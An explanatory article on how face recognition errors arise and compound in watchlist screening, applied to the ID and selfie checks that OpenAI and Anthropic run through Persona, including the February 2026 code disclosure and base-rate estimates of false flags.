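# Error Rates and Bias in Face Screening for Access to AI Systems

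## How face matching works and the two ways it goes wrong

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and reports how alike they are. People use it to unlock their phones, airlines to board passengers, and police to look for suspects. It has recently become part of signing up for some AI systems, whose providers ask for an identity document and a selfie before granting access. The vendors that run these checks also sell screening against a watchlist, a set of people whom a provider wants to refuse or examine. The software can wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). Who is harmed by either error depends on what the operator does with a match.

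An applicant scans the photo page of her passport with her phone and takes a selfie. The software cuts the portrait out of the scan, compares it with the selfie, and reports whether the two show the same person. If they do, and the passport is genuine, the provider has a name for the person holding the phone. A provider that also screens faces then compares her picture with the stored picture of everyone on the watchlist. Some watchlists hold only names, in which case there is no second face comparison. The provider then admits her, refuses her or passes her case to a person. Much of the confusion about error rates starts because a match in the first comparison lets her continue, while a match in the second stops her.

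### From a photograph to a match

A face recognition program first uses a detector to find the face in a picture, then a neural network to convert that face into a vector, a long list of numbers that relate to the person's identity (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). This vector is usually called a template, though developers also say "embedding" or "feature vector". The developer trains the network beforehand on photographs labelled by identity, so that it can extract a usable template from the face of someone it has never processed before. The program therefore contains no list of known people.

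A second program, usually a much simpler one, compares two templates and produces a similarity score. No standard governs how templates are made or compared. Each developer has its own kind of template and its own scale of scores, so a raw score means little by itself. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of teaching slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, gives an example using two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2021 algorithm from Idemia gave the pair a score of 7438.78 and a 2022 algorithm from Paravision gave it 0.38308, and both scores were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair 0.562, which was a failed match even though the number is higher than Paravision's.

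A score of 0.82 does not mean an 82% chance that the two pictures show the same person. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores this way. It is published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests in this field. Some vendors do tie their scale to an error rate. According to Aware's product documentation, *Comparison Scores*, a threshold of 4 corresponds to one false match in 10,000 comparisons of different people, a threshold of 5 would correspond to one in 100,000, and so on. Such a scale is more useful, but it covers only false matches. It doesn't show how often the software will miss a true match, which depends on the quality of the pictures.

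The operator picks a threshold, the score at or above which the system reports a match. Grother and colleagues illustrate this with a search whose five best candidates are Addis at 0.82, Bob at 0.44, Christophe at 0.38, David at 0.32 and Ernie at 0.30. With the threshold at 0.80, the system reports Addis. At 0.40 it reports Addis and Bob, and at 0.90 it reports nobody. The faces, templates and scores are the same each time, so the threshold is a policy choice made by whoever runs the system. According to NIST, operators usually choose it to hit a target rate of false alarms, sometimes for security reasons and sometimes to limit how many cases human reviewers must check. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The right value also changes with the developer, the algorithm and often the version, so an operator who installs an update and keeps the old threshold may change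 the policy without noticing.

### Verification, search and face analysis

The applicant's first comparison was a one-to-one verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. The second was a one-to-many search, which checks whether a person is among the people in a collection of pictures. The collection is called the gallery, and the new picture that the software compares against it is called the probe.

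Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat watchlist search as the general problem and verification as the special case where the gallery holds one face. Watchlist search is harder, though. If an applicant is not on a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the software has to give low scores to all 10,000, because a single high score is enough to flag her. In practice, some algorithms also take shortcuts that skip most of the gallery, so a search is not always just a series of one-to-one comparisons.

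A face search can be used to let people in or keep them out. A building can admit anyone whose face matches an enrolled tenant, while a casino can turn away anyone whose face matches one in a gallery of banned gamblers. Grother and colleagues call the casino's use "negative identification", because the system starts from the implicit claim that the person is not enrolled. Checking people against a watchlist before they can use an AI system is also negative identification. In investigative searches, which are common in police work, the operator sets the threshold to zero and the software returns, say, the 50 most similar faces whatever their scores. A person then has to judge them, and the list by itself is not evidence that any of the 50 is the right person.

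Unlike face matching, face analysis estimates traits such as age without trying to establish whose face it is. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, describes age estimators that take one image and return either a figure like 36.4 or a yes or no to "older than 25?" One variant also takes a second picture of the same person at a known age, but uses it to improve the estimate rather than to confirm identity. An age check of this kind does not compare the person against a watchlist.

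People often confuse these operations, partly because the terms are used inconsistently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), there is no universally accepted definition of facial recognition. The US Government Accountability Office has used the term to cover face detection and face analysis as well, while the Transportation Security Administration calls its own one-to-one checks "facial comparison". The confusion has also affected the debate about bias. Grother and colleagues complain that much of that debate cites two studies in which software did badly at classifying the sex of Black women. Those studies tested face analysis. They may well point to a real problem, but they did not measure how often a recognition algorithm mistakes one woman for another, which is the error rate needed to evaluate a watchlist gate.

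### Four error rates

Each of the two mistakes has a one-to-one version and a one-to-many version, so there are four error rates. Suppose a provider receives 10 million applicants a month and checks each one's face against a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and that 100 of the applicants are on the list.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. If a tester compares 100,000 pairs of strangers and 10 pairs reach the threshold, the FMR is 0.01%. The rate depends on which pairs are compared. Telling a young man from an old woman is easy, so NIST recommends using pairs of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity.

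The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below the threshold. If 1,000 applicants each submit a selfie and their own passport photo, and 5 of the pairs score below the threshold, the FNMR is 0.5%.

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. If 1,000 unlisted applicants go through the gate and 3 of them match somebody on the watchlist, the FPIR is 0.3%. A search that returns two wrong people counts once. The FMR is measured per comparison instead, and a single search may involve as many as 10,000 comparisons, each of which could produce a false match. A vendor who quotes an FMR for a search product is therefore normally quoting a much smaller number than an applicant's risk of being wrongly matched.

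The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. If the gate misses 8 of the 100 listed applicants, the FNIR is 8%. A search that returns somebody else with a high score, but not the applicant, still counts as a miss.

In the scenario, the FNIR applies to 100 people and the FPIR to the other 9,999,900. The provider can't tell from these rates alone how many of the flagged applicants are really on the list, because that also depends on the size of both groups. Either rate can look excellent on its own. If an operator sets the threshold so high that no score reaches it, the FPIR is zero but the FNIR is 100%. This is why Grother and colleagues respond to the claim "our algorithm is 99.5% accurate" with questions. If the figure is a hit rate, how big was the database? If it is the rate at which the system accepts the right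 people, how often does it accept the wrong ones at the same setting?

### Who pays for a false positive

Most people's intuitions about these errors come from phones. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint researcher at the agency, suggests that a reasonable phone lock might open for a random stranger once in 10,000 tries and refuse its owner once in 100,000. An owner who is refused can type her passcode. If the phone opens for a stranger, the owner has a security problem, but the stranger, whom the software misidentified, benefits from the error.

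When faces are screened against a watchlist, a false match harms the person being screened. She has done nothing wrong and is not on the list, but the system matches her to someone the provider wants to keep out. Patrick Grother of NIST told GCN (2018), a trade magazine for government technology, that a high false match rate makes an access lock insecure, but raises the chance of a false accusation when the aim is to find a bad actor. In visa checks and surveillance, a false positive can lead to detention or deportation. An AI provider has less power over an applicant than a border force does, but it can still refuse her access.

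Trying again also does little to fix a false positive. When a selfie fails to match its owner's passport, the cause is often a bad picture or a change in appearance, and a second attempt usually works. A false positive comes from a resemblance between two people, which is still there on the second attempt. Grother and colleagues added a photograph of NIST's Mei Ngan to a gallery of 12 million police photographs and searched it with a picture of her sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first. The scores were weak, so a strict threshold would have rejected the match, but a lax one would have accepted it. An innocent applicant with a close lookalike on a watchlist is in the same position as the sister, except that nobody at the provider knows the two are different people.

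The effect of a false negative also differs between systems. At the phone lock it annoys a legitimate user, but in the watchlist search it lets in a listed person, which harms the provider. Our applicant goes through both kinds of comparison within a minute or so, and she can be harmed by a false negative in the document check or a false positive in the watchlist search. A provider that runs both therefore has two thresholds to set, and a false positive is a security problem, as it is for the phone lock, only in the document check.

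Fiumara also points out that a false positive rate acceptable for a phone could cause many disruptions a day at an airport or a prison. Few strangers try to unlock any one phone, but almost everyone screened by a system with millions of applicants is a stranger to it.

### What NIST tests

Most published figures on these errors come from NIST. It has tested face recognition since 2000, for most of that time under the name Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), which still appears in older documents. In 2023 it split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers verification and search, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers age estimation, image quality and the detection of manipulated or staged photographs. NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated 2025) says the procedures for taking part did not change with the names.

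To take part, a developer signs an agreement and sends NIST compiled software, which NIST treats as a black box. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the testing process. NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on its machines as on the developer's, then runs it on photographs that NIST does not release. The software may not learn from the test images or contact a server, and NIST deletes all of a developer's reports if it catches the software making outside connections. Because NIST knows who is in each photograph, it can separate the scores for same-person pairs from those for different-person pairs and compute the error rates at any threshold. Developers may submit a new version only once every four months, partly to stop them tuning their software to the test.

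Taking part in NIST's face recognition tests is voluntary, free and open to organisations anywhere. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test by March 2026. NIST publishes the results under each organisation's name. A vendor that doesn't take part has no public NIST results, but that doesn't mean its algorithm performs badly.

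Vendors often cite their NIST results, which are very good evidence for comparing algorithms but do not certify a product. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), which covers the one-to-many test, does not require the software to be in production or on sale, and it requires anyone who cites the results to add that they "do not constitute an endorsement" by NIST. Charles Romine, then director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told Congress in 2020 that the submissions were prototypes and not necessarily available as finished products (Romine, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*). A customer may also be using a different version from the one tested. Under the 2019 rules, NIST ran only a developer's two most recent algorithms on new sets of photographs, so a customer still using an older one might find no current figures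 for it.

Even when the algorithm is identical, the NIST test leaves out much of the screening process. It does not measure how often the camera or app rejects a picture or what human reviewers do with a match, and it uses NIST's photographs and gallery rather than the provider's. Grother and colleagues therefore say the system's owner should measure the algorithm it uses on its own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory. This is good advice but hard to follow completely, because nobody knows for certain who the impostors are in live operation, as NIST acknowledges in its slides, and a listed person whom the search missed looks like any other customer in the provider's records.

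## Finding out what an AI provider's check compares

NIST's figures help only someone who knows which comparison a provider runs, and AI providers seldom describe their checks in that much detail. An applicant may know only that she typed her name, photographed her passport, took a selfie and then lost access. Any of those steps could have been the reason. Before looking up an error rate, an assessor should get answers to five questions:

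- Whom does the provider check, and when? It might check everyone at sign-up, or only people who want a certain feature or whose accounts look suspicious.
- What does the software take from the person: typed details, the text on a document, the portrait on the document, or a selfie?
- Does it compare a face with one other face, or with a gallery of thousands?
- If there is a list, who is on it and who put them there?
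- Does a match lead to a refusal, a delay, a request for more evidence, or a referral to a human reviewer?

The relevant error rate depends on what the provider's check compares. If it compares a selfie only with the applicant's own passport, the false non-match rate applies, and the size of any watchlist is irrelevant. If it searches a gallery, the false positive identification rate for a gallery of that size applies. If it screens only names, no face recognition figure applies, however well the vendor's algorithm did in NIST's tests.

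Lists also differ in what a match implies. Sanctions lists name people and organisations with whom a government restricts dealings. The best known American one is the Specially Designated Nationals list, maintained by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Lists of politically exposed persons (PEPs) cover people in prominent public positions, and often their relatives and close associates. Banks examine these people more closely because of the risk of bribery. A person can be on a PEP list without having done anything wrong, so a match justifies a second look but is a poor reason for refusal. These lists can also be broad. Persona, the vendor that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, says on its *Watchlists* product page that its PEP screening draws partly on proprietary sources covering community, civil-society and journalistic organisations.

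A provider can also compile its own list of banned users. Face search would be an obvious way to recognize a banned user who returns under a new name, because his face is the same and the provider may already have access to his selfie. An assessor should ask about such a list separately, since a provider could truthfully deny using PEP data and still keep one.

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI uses Persona, an identity verification company in San Francisco, for several checks that are easy to confuse. The broadest is sanctions screening at sign-up. In Persona's case study on OpenAI, Jake Brill, who led product for OpenAI's integrity team, says OpenAI wanted to keep sanctioned people out without making sign-up difficult. Asking everyone for a government ID seemed excessive, so OpenAI chose to screen new users' details against sanctions lists. Brill describes having to decide whether a partial name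 match should count, which parts of a birth date must agree, and what to do when the name and place match but there is no birth date.

All of this is text matching. OpenAI adopted the screening to avoid asking everyone for documents, so most people screened have presumably not supplied a photograph that could be searched against anything.

Persona reports that OpenAI screens millions of users a month this way, over 99% of them automatically. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, since an automatic decision can be wrong. In the scenario of 10 million applicants a month, up to 100,000 people would still need to be handled another way. Persona says it adjusted the match settings during OpenAI's evaluation and cut the hit rate by over 40%, but it doesn't give the starting rate or the number of true matches lost. Stricter name matching, like a higher face threshold, can reduce false matches but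 miss more true ones. OpenAI can respond to a hit with further verification or a manual review instead of a refusal.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a separate organisation check for developers who want to use certain advanced models through its API, the interface that lets other software use OpenAI's models. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI gave misuse by "a small minority of developers" as the reason. A person has to show a government ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation in 90 days. OpenAI lists a mismatch between the portrait and the selfie among the causes of failure, so the check includes a one-to-one comparison. The 90-day rule requires some record of IDs already used, but a document number would be enough for that, so the rule is not evidence of a face gallery.

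Passing Persona's check does not guarantee access. OpenAI also requires it for Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who use its models in security work. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user who completed the identity check and was then told that his identity "couldn't be verified" or his account "is ineligible". This is one user's account, but the message could mean a failed face match, a problem with the document or a rule about accounts, so an applicant can't tell from it why he was refused.

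The third use of selfies is in age checks. ChatGPT predicts whether a user is under 18 and applies teen protections if it thinks so. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, some adults can have these removed by verifying their age through Persona. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported that this involved uploading a government ID and taking a selfie. ConsolePCGaming quotes OpenAI as saying that it learns only that the user is an adult and age information such as a birth date, and that Persona deletes what the user submitted. An adult who failed the check could keep using ChatGPT with the protections in place, but in some countries users must now verify their age before they can continue, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*.

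OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* also describes a more general check. It tells users that the company occasionally asks for more information, such as a copy of a government ID, to make sure they are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions. It doesn't explain what prompts a request or what the company compares the ID with.

### The February 2026 disclosure

On February 16, 2026, three researchers who go by vmfunc, MDLcsgo and DziurwaF published an analysis of Persona code they had found on an openly accessible server. L33tz reports in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the code ran to 2,456 files and included 269 verification checks. Some compared selfies with watchlist photographs or pictures of politically exposed persons and produced similarity scores. One was called "Selfie Suspicious Entity Detection", which the researchers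 took to mean that the software could flag a person as suspicious based on their face alone.

The researchers also pointed to a Persona host named openai-watchlistdb. *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026) traced it to November 2023 through certificate logs, which are public records of websites' security certificates. That was about 18 months before OpenAI told users of any identity verification requirement. L33tz quotes the researchers' suspicion that OpenAI had gone from checking users against a federal list to building a watchlist of all its users. The story spread quickly, partly because the chat platform Discord had been trying out Persona for age checks. Discord then dropped Persona, but OpenAI continued to use it for age verification, according to *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026).

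The code and the host are separate pieces of evidence. The certificate logs show that the host was in service for 27 months, but not what it compared. The code came from a different server, under the domain withpersona-gov.com, and covers features that Persona offers to many kinds of customers, including banks. In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), wrote that the server was an isolated test system with no customer data. He said the files held only frontend code, the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser, which anyone could already download in a less readable form. Persona later added, in a clarification printed in Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), that no customer uses all 269 checks. The presence of a check in this code is therefore good evidence that Persona has built it, but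 very weak evidence that OpenAI has turned it on.

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, answered some of the researchers' questions by email, and vmfunc published the exchange. Song wrote that openai-watchlistdb is a copy of Persona's watchlist product that serves only OpenAI. He said it compares a name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, does not use PEP lists, and stores none of the data sent to it. When vmfunc pressed him on the face checks in the code, he said the deployment has "no code references whatsoever to any biometric processing". He also supplied a signed statement to back the correspondence.

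vmfunc could not inspect the server and recorded all this as Persona's unverified position, while noting that the claim about the code is unusually easy to disprove if the code ever becomes public. Song's account does fit the case study, in which Brill talks only about names, dates and places. The sanctions screening was not secret either, since Biometric Update had mentioned it in 2025. But Song runs the company under suspicion, and nobody independent has confirmed what he wrote. It is also unclear exactly which lists OpenAI uses. The case study advertises more than 100 sanctions and warning lists around the world, whereas Song named only OFAC's.

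By vmfunc's count, Song fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions and partly answered three. He did not explain what makes a selfie a "suspicious entity". The name could equally describe a search against faces from earlier fraud attempts or a program that examines one picture for signs of tampering, without comparing it to a gallery of faces. An assessor would need different error rates for these two checks.

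### Screening names first or searching faces first

Persona sells a "portrait match" feature that it says evaluates whether a user resembles a known PEP or sanctioned person, and it recommends comparing portraits when text matches are inconclusive. According to Song, the comparison runs only if the customer has turned the feature on, the person has agreed to a consent notice, and the person's other details have already matched a list entry. He told vmfunc that Persona added the feature because over 99% of its watchlist and PEP hits are false, and a photograph can clear many of them automatically.

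Screening names before comparing faces is very different from a face search, even though both compare a selfie with a watchlist photograph. In the scenario, a provider that searches every applicant's face against all 10,000 listed faces makes about 100 billion comparisons a month. Suppose instead that it screens names first, that a photograph of every listed person is available, and, for illustration, that 1% of applicants each match one listed person's name. The face software then makes about 100,000 comparisons a month, a million times fewer, and each is close to a one-to-one verification.

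The effect of a false match also changes. The name screening has already flagged the applicant, and a chance resemblance stops the software from clearing that flag.

Song argued that for this reason the feature "can never hurt". This is nearly right if the alternative is name screening alone, but when both the name and the face seem to match, a reviewer may too readily conclude that the person is on the list. The pairs that reach the face comparison are also unusually hard to tell apart. Two people who share a name, a birth date and a country are usually of the same sex and age, and often of similar ethnicity, so an error rate measured on random pairs of strangers would make the feature look safer than it is. A false non-match could also do harm by clearing someone who is on the list.

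Song said that businesses often run name screening on unverified profiles, so a sanctioned person can evade it by typing another name. A face search is harder to evade in this way, which is its main attraction, but it requires a selfie from every applicant and a usable photograph of everyone on the list.

Persona's product page also lists a "portrait check", which checks whether a portrait shows a sanctioned person. Its short description does not mention a prior name match. Song's three conditions may well apply to this check. An assessor should still ask the provider for its configuration, because Persona's customers choose which checks to run and what to do with the results.

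### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for identity documents in April 2026, also through Persona. Its *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have a physical government ID and a phone with a camera ready, because they may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic can ask for verification when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures, a category that could cover almost anything.

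In June 2026 a spokesperson, Michael Aciman, described the requirement more narrowly. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), he said it applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. He was explaining a new privacy policy that took effect on July 8 and, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, covers only consumer accounts. The help page describes verification for organisations too, so his "small subset" may not include everyone whom Anthropic checks.

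SC Media also reported that the data could include a facial geometry template. This suggests that software processes the face, but it doesn't show what the face is compared with, because any face comparison needs a template. The software most likely compares it with the portrait on the user's own ID. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who the user is, but later on the same page it says it also uses the data to meet its "legal and safety obligations". That wording could cover screening the name on the document against a sanctions list, though Anthropic does not mention watchlists on the page.

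Users whose verification fails get several attempts and can then contact Anthropic. The page also lists repeated violations of Anthropic's policies as one possible reason for a ban after verification. In October 2026, some users offered a different explanation, saying they had lost their accounts immediately after uploading Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected their complaints, including one from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. One user in Georgia received a letter stating that automated systems had found many signals of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them. Some people with Chinese passports said they had passed. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints.

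Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's regional rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported country such as Russia or China, companies registered there and their employees abroad, and companies controlled by people or organisations from those countries. A passport doesn't prove that its holder falls into any of these groups. Nobody has established that the uploads triggered the bans. If they did, the most likely cause is the issuing country on the document, and better face recognition would not have helped these users.

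### What is documented, alleged and denied

The table sorts the main claims by the evidence for them. "Documented" means that the provider or a named employee has described the practice.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI screens new users against sanctions lists | Documented | Brill, in Persona's case study |
| OpenAI and Anthropic ask some users for an ID and a selfie | Documented | The companies' help pages |
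| Persona can compare selfies with photographs of sanctioned or politically exposed people | Present in vendor code | Persona also advertises it |
| Persona can label a selfie a "suspicious entity" | Present in vendor code | Song did not explain the check to vmfunc |
| OpenAI's watchlist host compares faces | Alleged and denied | Inferred from Persona's general code; Song says the host has no biometric code |
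| OpenAI is building a watchlist of all its users | Alleged and denied | The researchers' suspicion, in L33tz; Song says the host uses public lists and stores nothing |
| Persona sends OpenAI users' data to financial crime agencies in the US and Canada | Alleged and denied | Online speculation after the disclosure; Song's denial |
| Anthropic bans people for verifying with a Russian passport | Alleged | Users' reports in Meduza; no comment from Anthropic by October 29, 2026 |

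Nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic searches selfies against a face watchlist. There is also a specific denial for OpenAI, but it is unverified and covers only the sanctions service, not every selfie check. Song's assurances do not cover Anthropic, which started its checks two months after he wrote them and could in principle turn on any feature that Persona offers its customers. The simplest way to find out would be to ask Anthropic whether it uses Persona's watchlist product and, if so, whether portrait comparison is on.

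Even for the documented checks, most of the numbers an assessor needs seem to be unpublished. Song's figure of over 99% false hits covers all of Persona's customers and includes PEP screening, so OpenAI's share could be quite different. OpenAI has not said how many sign-ups produce a hit, how many of those people must then show an ID, or how many it finally refuses. Anthropic has not said how large its "small subset" is. For the selfie comparisons, neither company appears to have named the algorithm or its threshold, or to have published false match and false non-match rates, either overall or by user group. Song also did not answer vmfunc's question about Persona's liveness test, which checks for signs that the camera is seeing a fake instead of a live person. The exposed code can label a selfie "High Risk" based on that test and recommend automatic rejection, and Persona has not said how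 often this happens to genuine users.

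## Estimating how many legitimate users will be flagged

If a provider searches every selfie against a gallery of watchlist faces, an unlisted applicant's risk of being flagged is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which measures errors per search. Vendors more often quote a false match rate (FMR), which measures errors per comparison. An assessor who knows the FMR and the gallery size can usually estimate the FPIR with simple arithmetic.

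### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Take an unlisted applicant and one face on the watchlist. The chance that the software wrongly matches them is the FMR, so the chance that it keeps them apart is 1 − FMR. She gets through only if it keeps her apart from every face in the gallery. If there are N faces, and the comparisons are independent of each other, the chance of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. Otherwise the search returns at least one wrong person, so:

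FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022, calls this the binomial model. When the FMR is far below 1/N, a simpler approximation will do:

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

The approximation is a little too high because it counts an applicant twice if she matches two listed people. In one of NIST's examples, with a gallery of 20,000 faces and an FMR of one in 100,000, the approximation gives 20% and the full formula gives 18%. The gap widens as N × FMR grows. With a million faces and an FMR of one in a million, the approximation gives 100% and the full formula gives 63%.

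In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats. The software has an FMR of one in a million, roughly what Apple claims for the face lock on its phones. The FPIR is 500 × 0.000001, or one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino wrongly flags five of them. This number doesn't depend on how many real cheats visit. If one cheat turns up that day and the software catches him, five of the six flagged visitors are innocent.

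### The AI provider's false flags

The provider in the scenario has a gallery 20 times the size of the casino's, and 10 million applicants a month. At the same FMR of one in a million, the approximation gives an FPIR of 1% and the full formula gives 0.995%. The search flags about 99,500 of the 9,999,900 applicants each month who are not on the list.

According to Biometric Update, an FMR of one in a million is the default at which NIST reports its one-to-one results. Even at that rate, the provider gets about 100,000 false matches each month because it makes 100 billion comparisons. The number of people flagged is slightly lower because a few hundred applicants match two listed people.

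Suppose also that the search misses 5% of the listed applicants and catches 95 of the 100. Precision, the share of flagged applicants who are on the list, is then 95 out of 99,595, or about 0.1%. A reviewer who opened these cases in random order would see roughly a thousand wrongly flagged applicants for each listed one.

The table repeats the calculation for lower FMRs, still assuming that the software misses 5% of listed people. Lowering the FMR without raising that percentage requires better software or better photographs, because a stricter threshold alone would miss more listed people.

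| FMR | FPIR | False flags a month | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.995% | 99,500 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Even at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100 million, more than 90% of flags are wrong. The FMR must fall to about one in a billion before a flagged applicant has an even chance of being on the list.

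### Why rare targets make most flags wrong

One applicant in 100,000 is on the watchlist. At the rates in the first row, the search flags 95% of listed people and about 1% of everyone else, so a flag makes an applicant about 95 times more likely to be listed. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the probability that a flagged applicant is listed is still only about one in 1,000.

NIST contrasts watchlists with airport boarding gates, where nearly everyone who walks up is in the gallery. At a gate with the same two error rates and 10,000 passengers, 9,900 of them enrolled, the software would correctly match 9,405 passengers and wrongly match one of the 100 who aren't enrolled, for a precision of 99.99%. With the same error rates, almost all watchlist matches are wrong because so few of the people scanned are on the list.

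Catching more of the listed people barely improves precision. If the search found all 100 instead of 95, precision would rise from 0.095% to 0.100%. If all 10,000 people on the watchlist applied in the same month, precision would rise to about 9%, the same gain as from an FMR 100 times lower. Software quality does matter, as the table shows, but an FPIR of 1% or 0.1% is still far above the share of applicants who are listed, which here is one in 100,000. For most flags to be right, the FPIR has to be below that share.

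The same arithmetic applies to names, and it probably explains Song's figure of over 99% false hits at Persona.

### Longer lists and repeated searches

At an FMR of one in a million, each face the provider adds to its watchlist produces about 10 more false flags a month. In the scenario, 100 of the 10,000 listed people apply each month, so an average listed face produces a correct flag about once every nine years. A provider that adds names "just in case" has probably not calculated this tradeoff.

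If the list grows tenfold to 100,000 faces, the FPIR rises to 9.5% and the search flags about 950,000 unlisted applicants a month. Precision stays near 0.1% if ten times as many listed people apply, but falls if the people added to the list are less likely to apply than those already on it.

N also counts images rather than people. One of NIST's test galleries holds about 728,000 images of 350,000 people. Storing several photographs of each listed person therefore increases N, although false flags won't rise quite in proportion, because two pictures of the same person tend to match the same lookalikes.

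Repeated screening is harder to calculate. Suppose the provider searches the same 10 million users every month for a year. If each search were independent, an unlisted user would have an 11% chance of at least one false flag, and about 1.1 million people would get one. But repeating a search with the same photograph, software, gallery and threshold normally gives the same result, so only the same 99,500 people would be falsely flagged each month. If users submit new selfies, the number of people flagged falls somewhere in between, since a change of light or expression can push a borderline pair over the threshold. In all three cases the provider can expect about 1.2 million false flags over the year, spread over different numbers of people. A user with a close lookalike on the list may be flagged every month.

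Adding faces to the list gives every existing user another chance of being falsely flagged. Suppose the provider has 120 million accounts and adds 100 faces. Searching those faces against all the accounts takes 12 billion comparisons and produces about 12,000 false flags, nearly all of them for users who passed the check when they signed up.

### Algorithms that do not follow the formula

The binomial model is right only for software that compares the probe with each gallery face separately. Most search algorithms work this way, according to NIST, but "a significant minority" do not.

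Some developers adjust each candidate's score after the comparisons, using the scores of everyone else in the gallery from the same search. Others build a graph linking the templates of similar faces before any search, then search by following the links, which skips most of the gallery. With both methods, the score for a pair of photographs can change when the provider adds or removes other people. Some of these algorithms keep the FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows.

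A constant FPIR suits a national database, but it isn't necessarily low. If the software flags 1% of unlisted people when it searches a gallery of 10 million, it will also flag about 1% with a gallery of 10,000, so keeping the list short won't reduce the provider's rate of false flags. An assessor can find out which kind of software a vendor sells by asking for the FPIR at two gallery sizes with the threshold unchanged. NIST advises testing search algorithms separately.

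### Current accuracy in NIST's searches

The newest results date from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), Idemia's division that sells to governments, announced that its algorithm had come first in NIST's largest test, a search of 12 million police photographs. It also came first in matching visa photographs with border photographs, with over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings but not the error rates required for the formula.

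Error rates are available only for slightly older results. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2026) gives figures for the leading algorithm in what was then the latest NIST report. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) covers several vendors. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* is a developer's account of an earlier round, unusually candid in comparing the company's result with the winner's.

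| Result | Gallery | FPIR | FNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading algorithm, in Kim and colleagues | Over 10 million people, probably police photographs | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| SenseTime, Innovatrics, Idemia and NEC, in ID Tech | Not stated | 0.1% | 0.10% to 0.15% |
| Best algorithm, in Neurotechnology | 12 million police photographs | 0.3% | 0.12% |
| Neurotechnology's own algorithm | 12 million police photographs | 0.3% | 0.65% |

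The leading algorithm's figures are the same as those ID Tech gave for NEC in 2024, so they may not describe a new measurement. Accuracy on police photographs was already near this level in February 2023, when Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that Idemia had matched 99.88% of faces in the same category. Comparisons across years need some care because NIST closed its face tests in the summer of 2025 to bring in new sets of photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

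All the miss rates in the table are far below the scenario's 5%, but old photographs can raise them well above it. Grother reports results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched 1.6 million border photographs. When the stored photograph was ten years old and showed the person in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. The algorithm did best on people aged 30 to 60.

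Readers also have to check whether a miss rate involves a threshold, because NIST publishes some rates for investigative searches, which use none. Neurotechnology's algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.13% of those searches, a fifth of its miss rate with a threshold. NIST explained in 2019 that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranks first, but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones. The miss rate with a threshold is the one that applies to a watchlist gate that acts on matches automatically.

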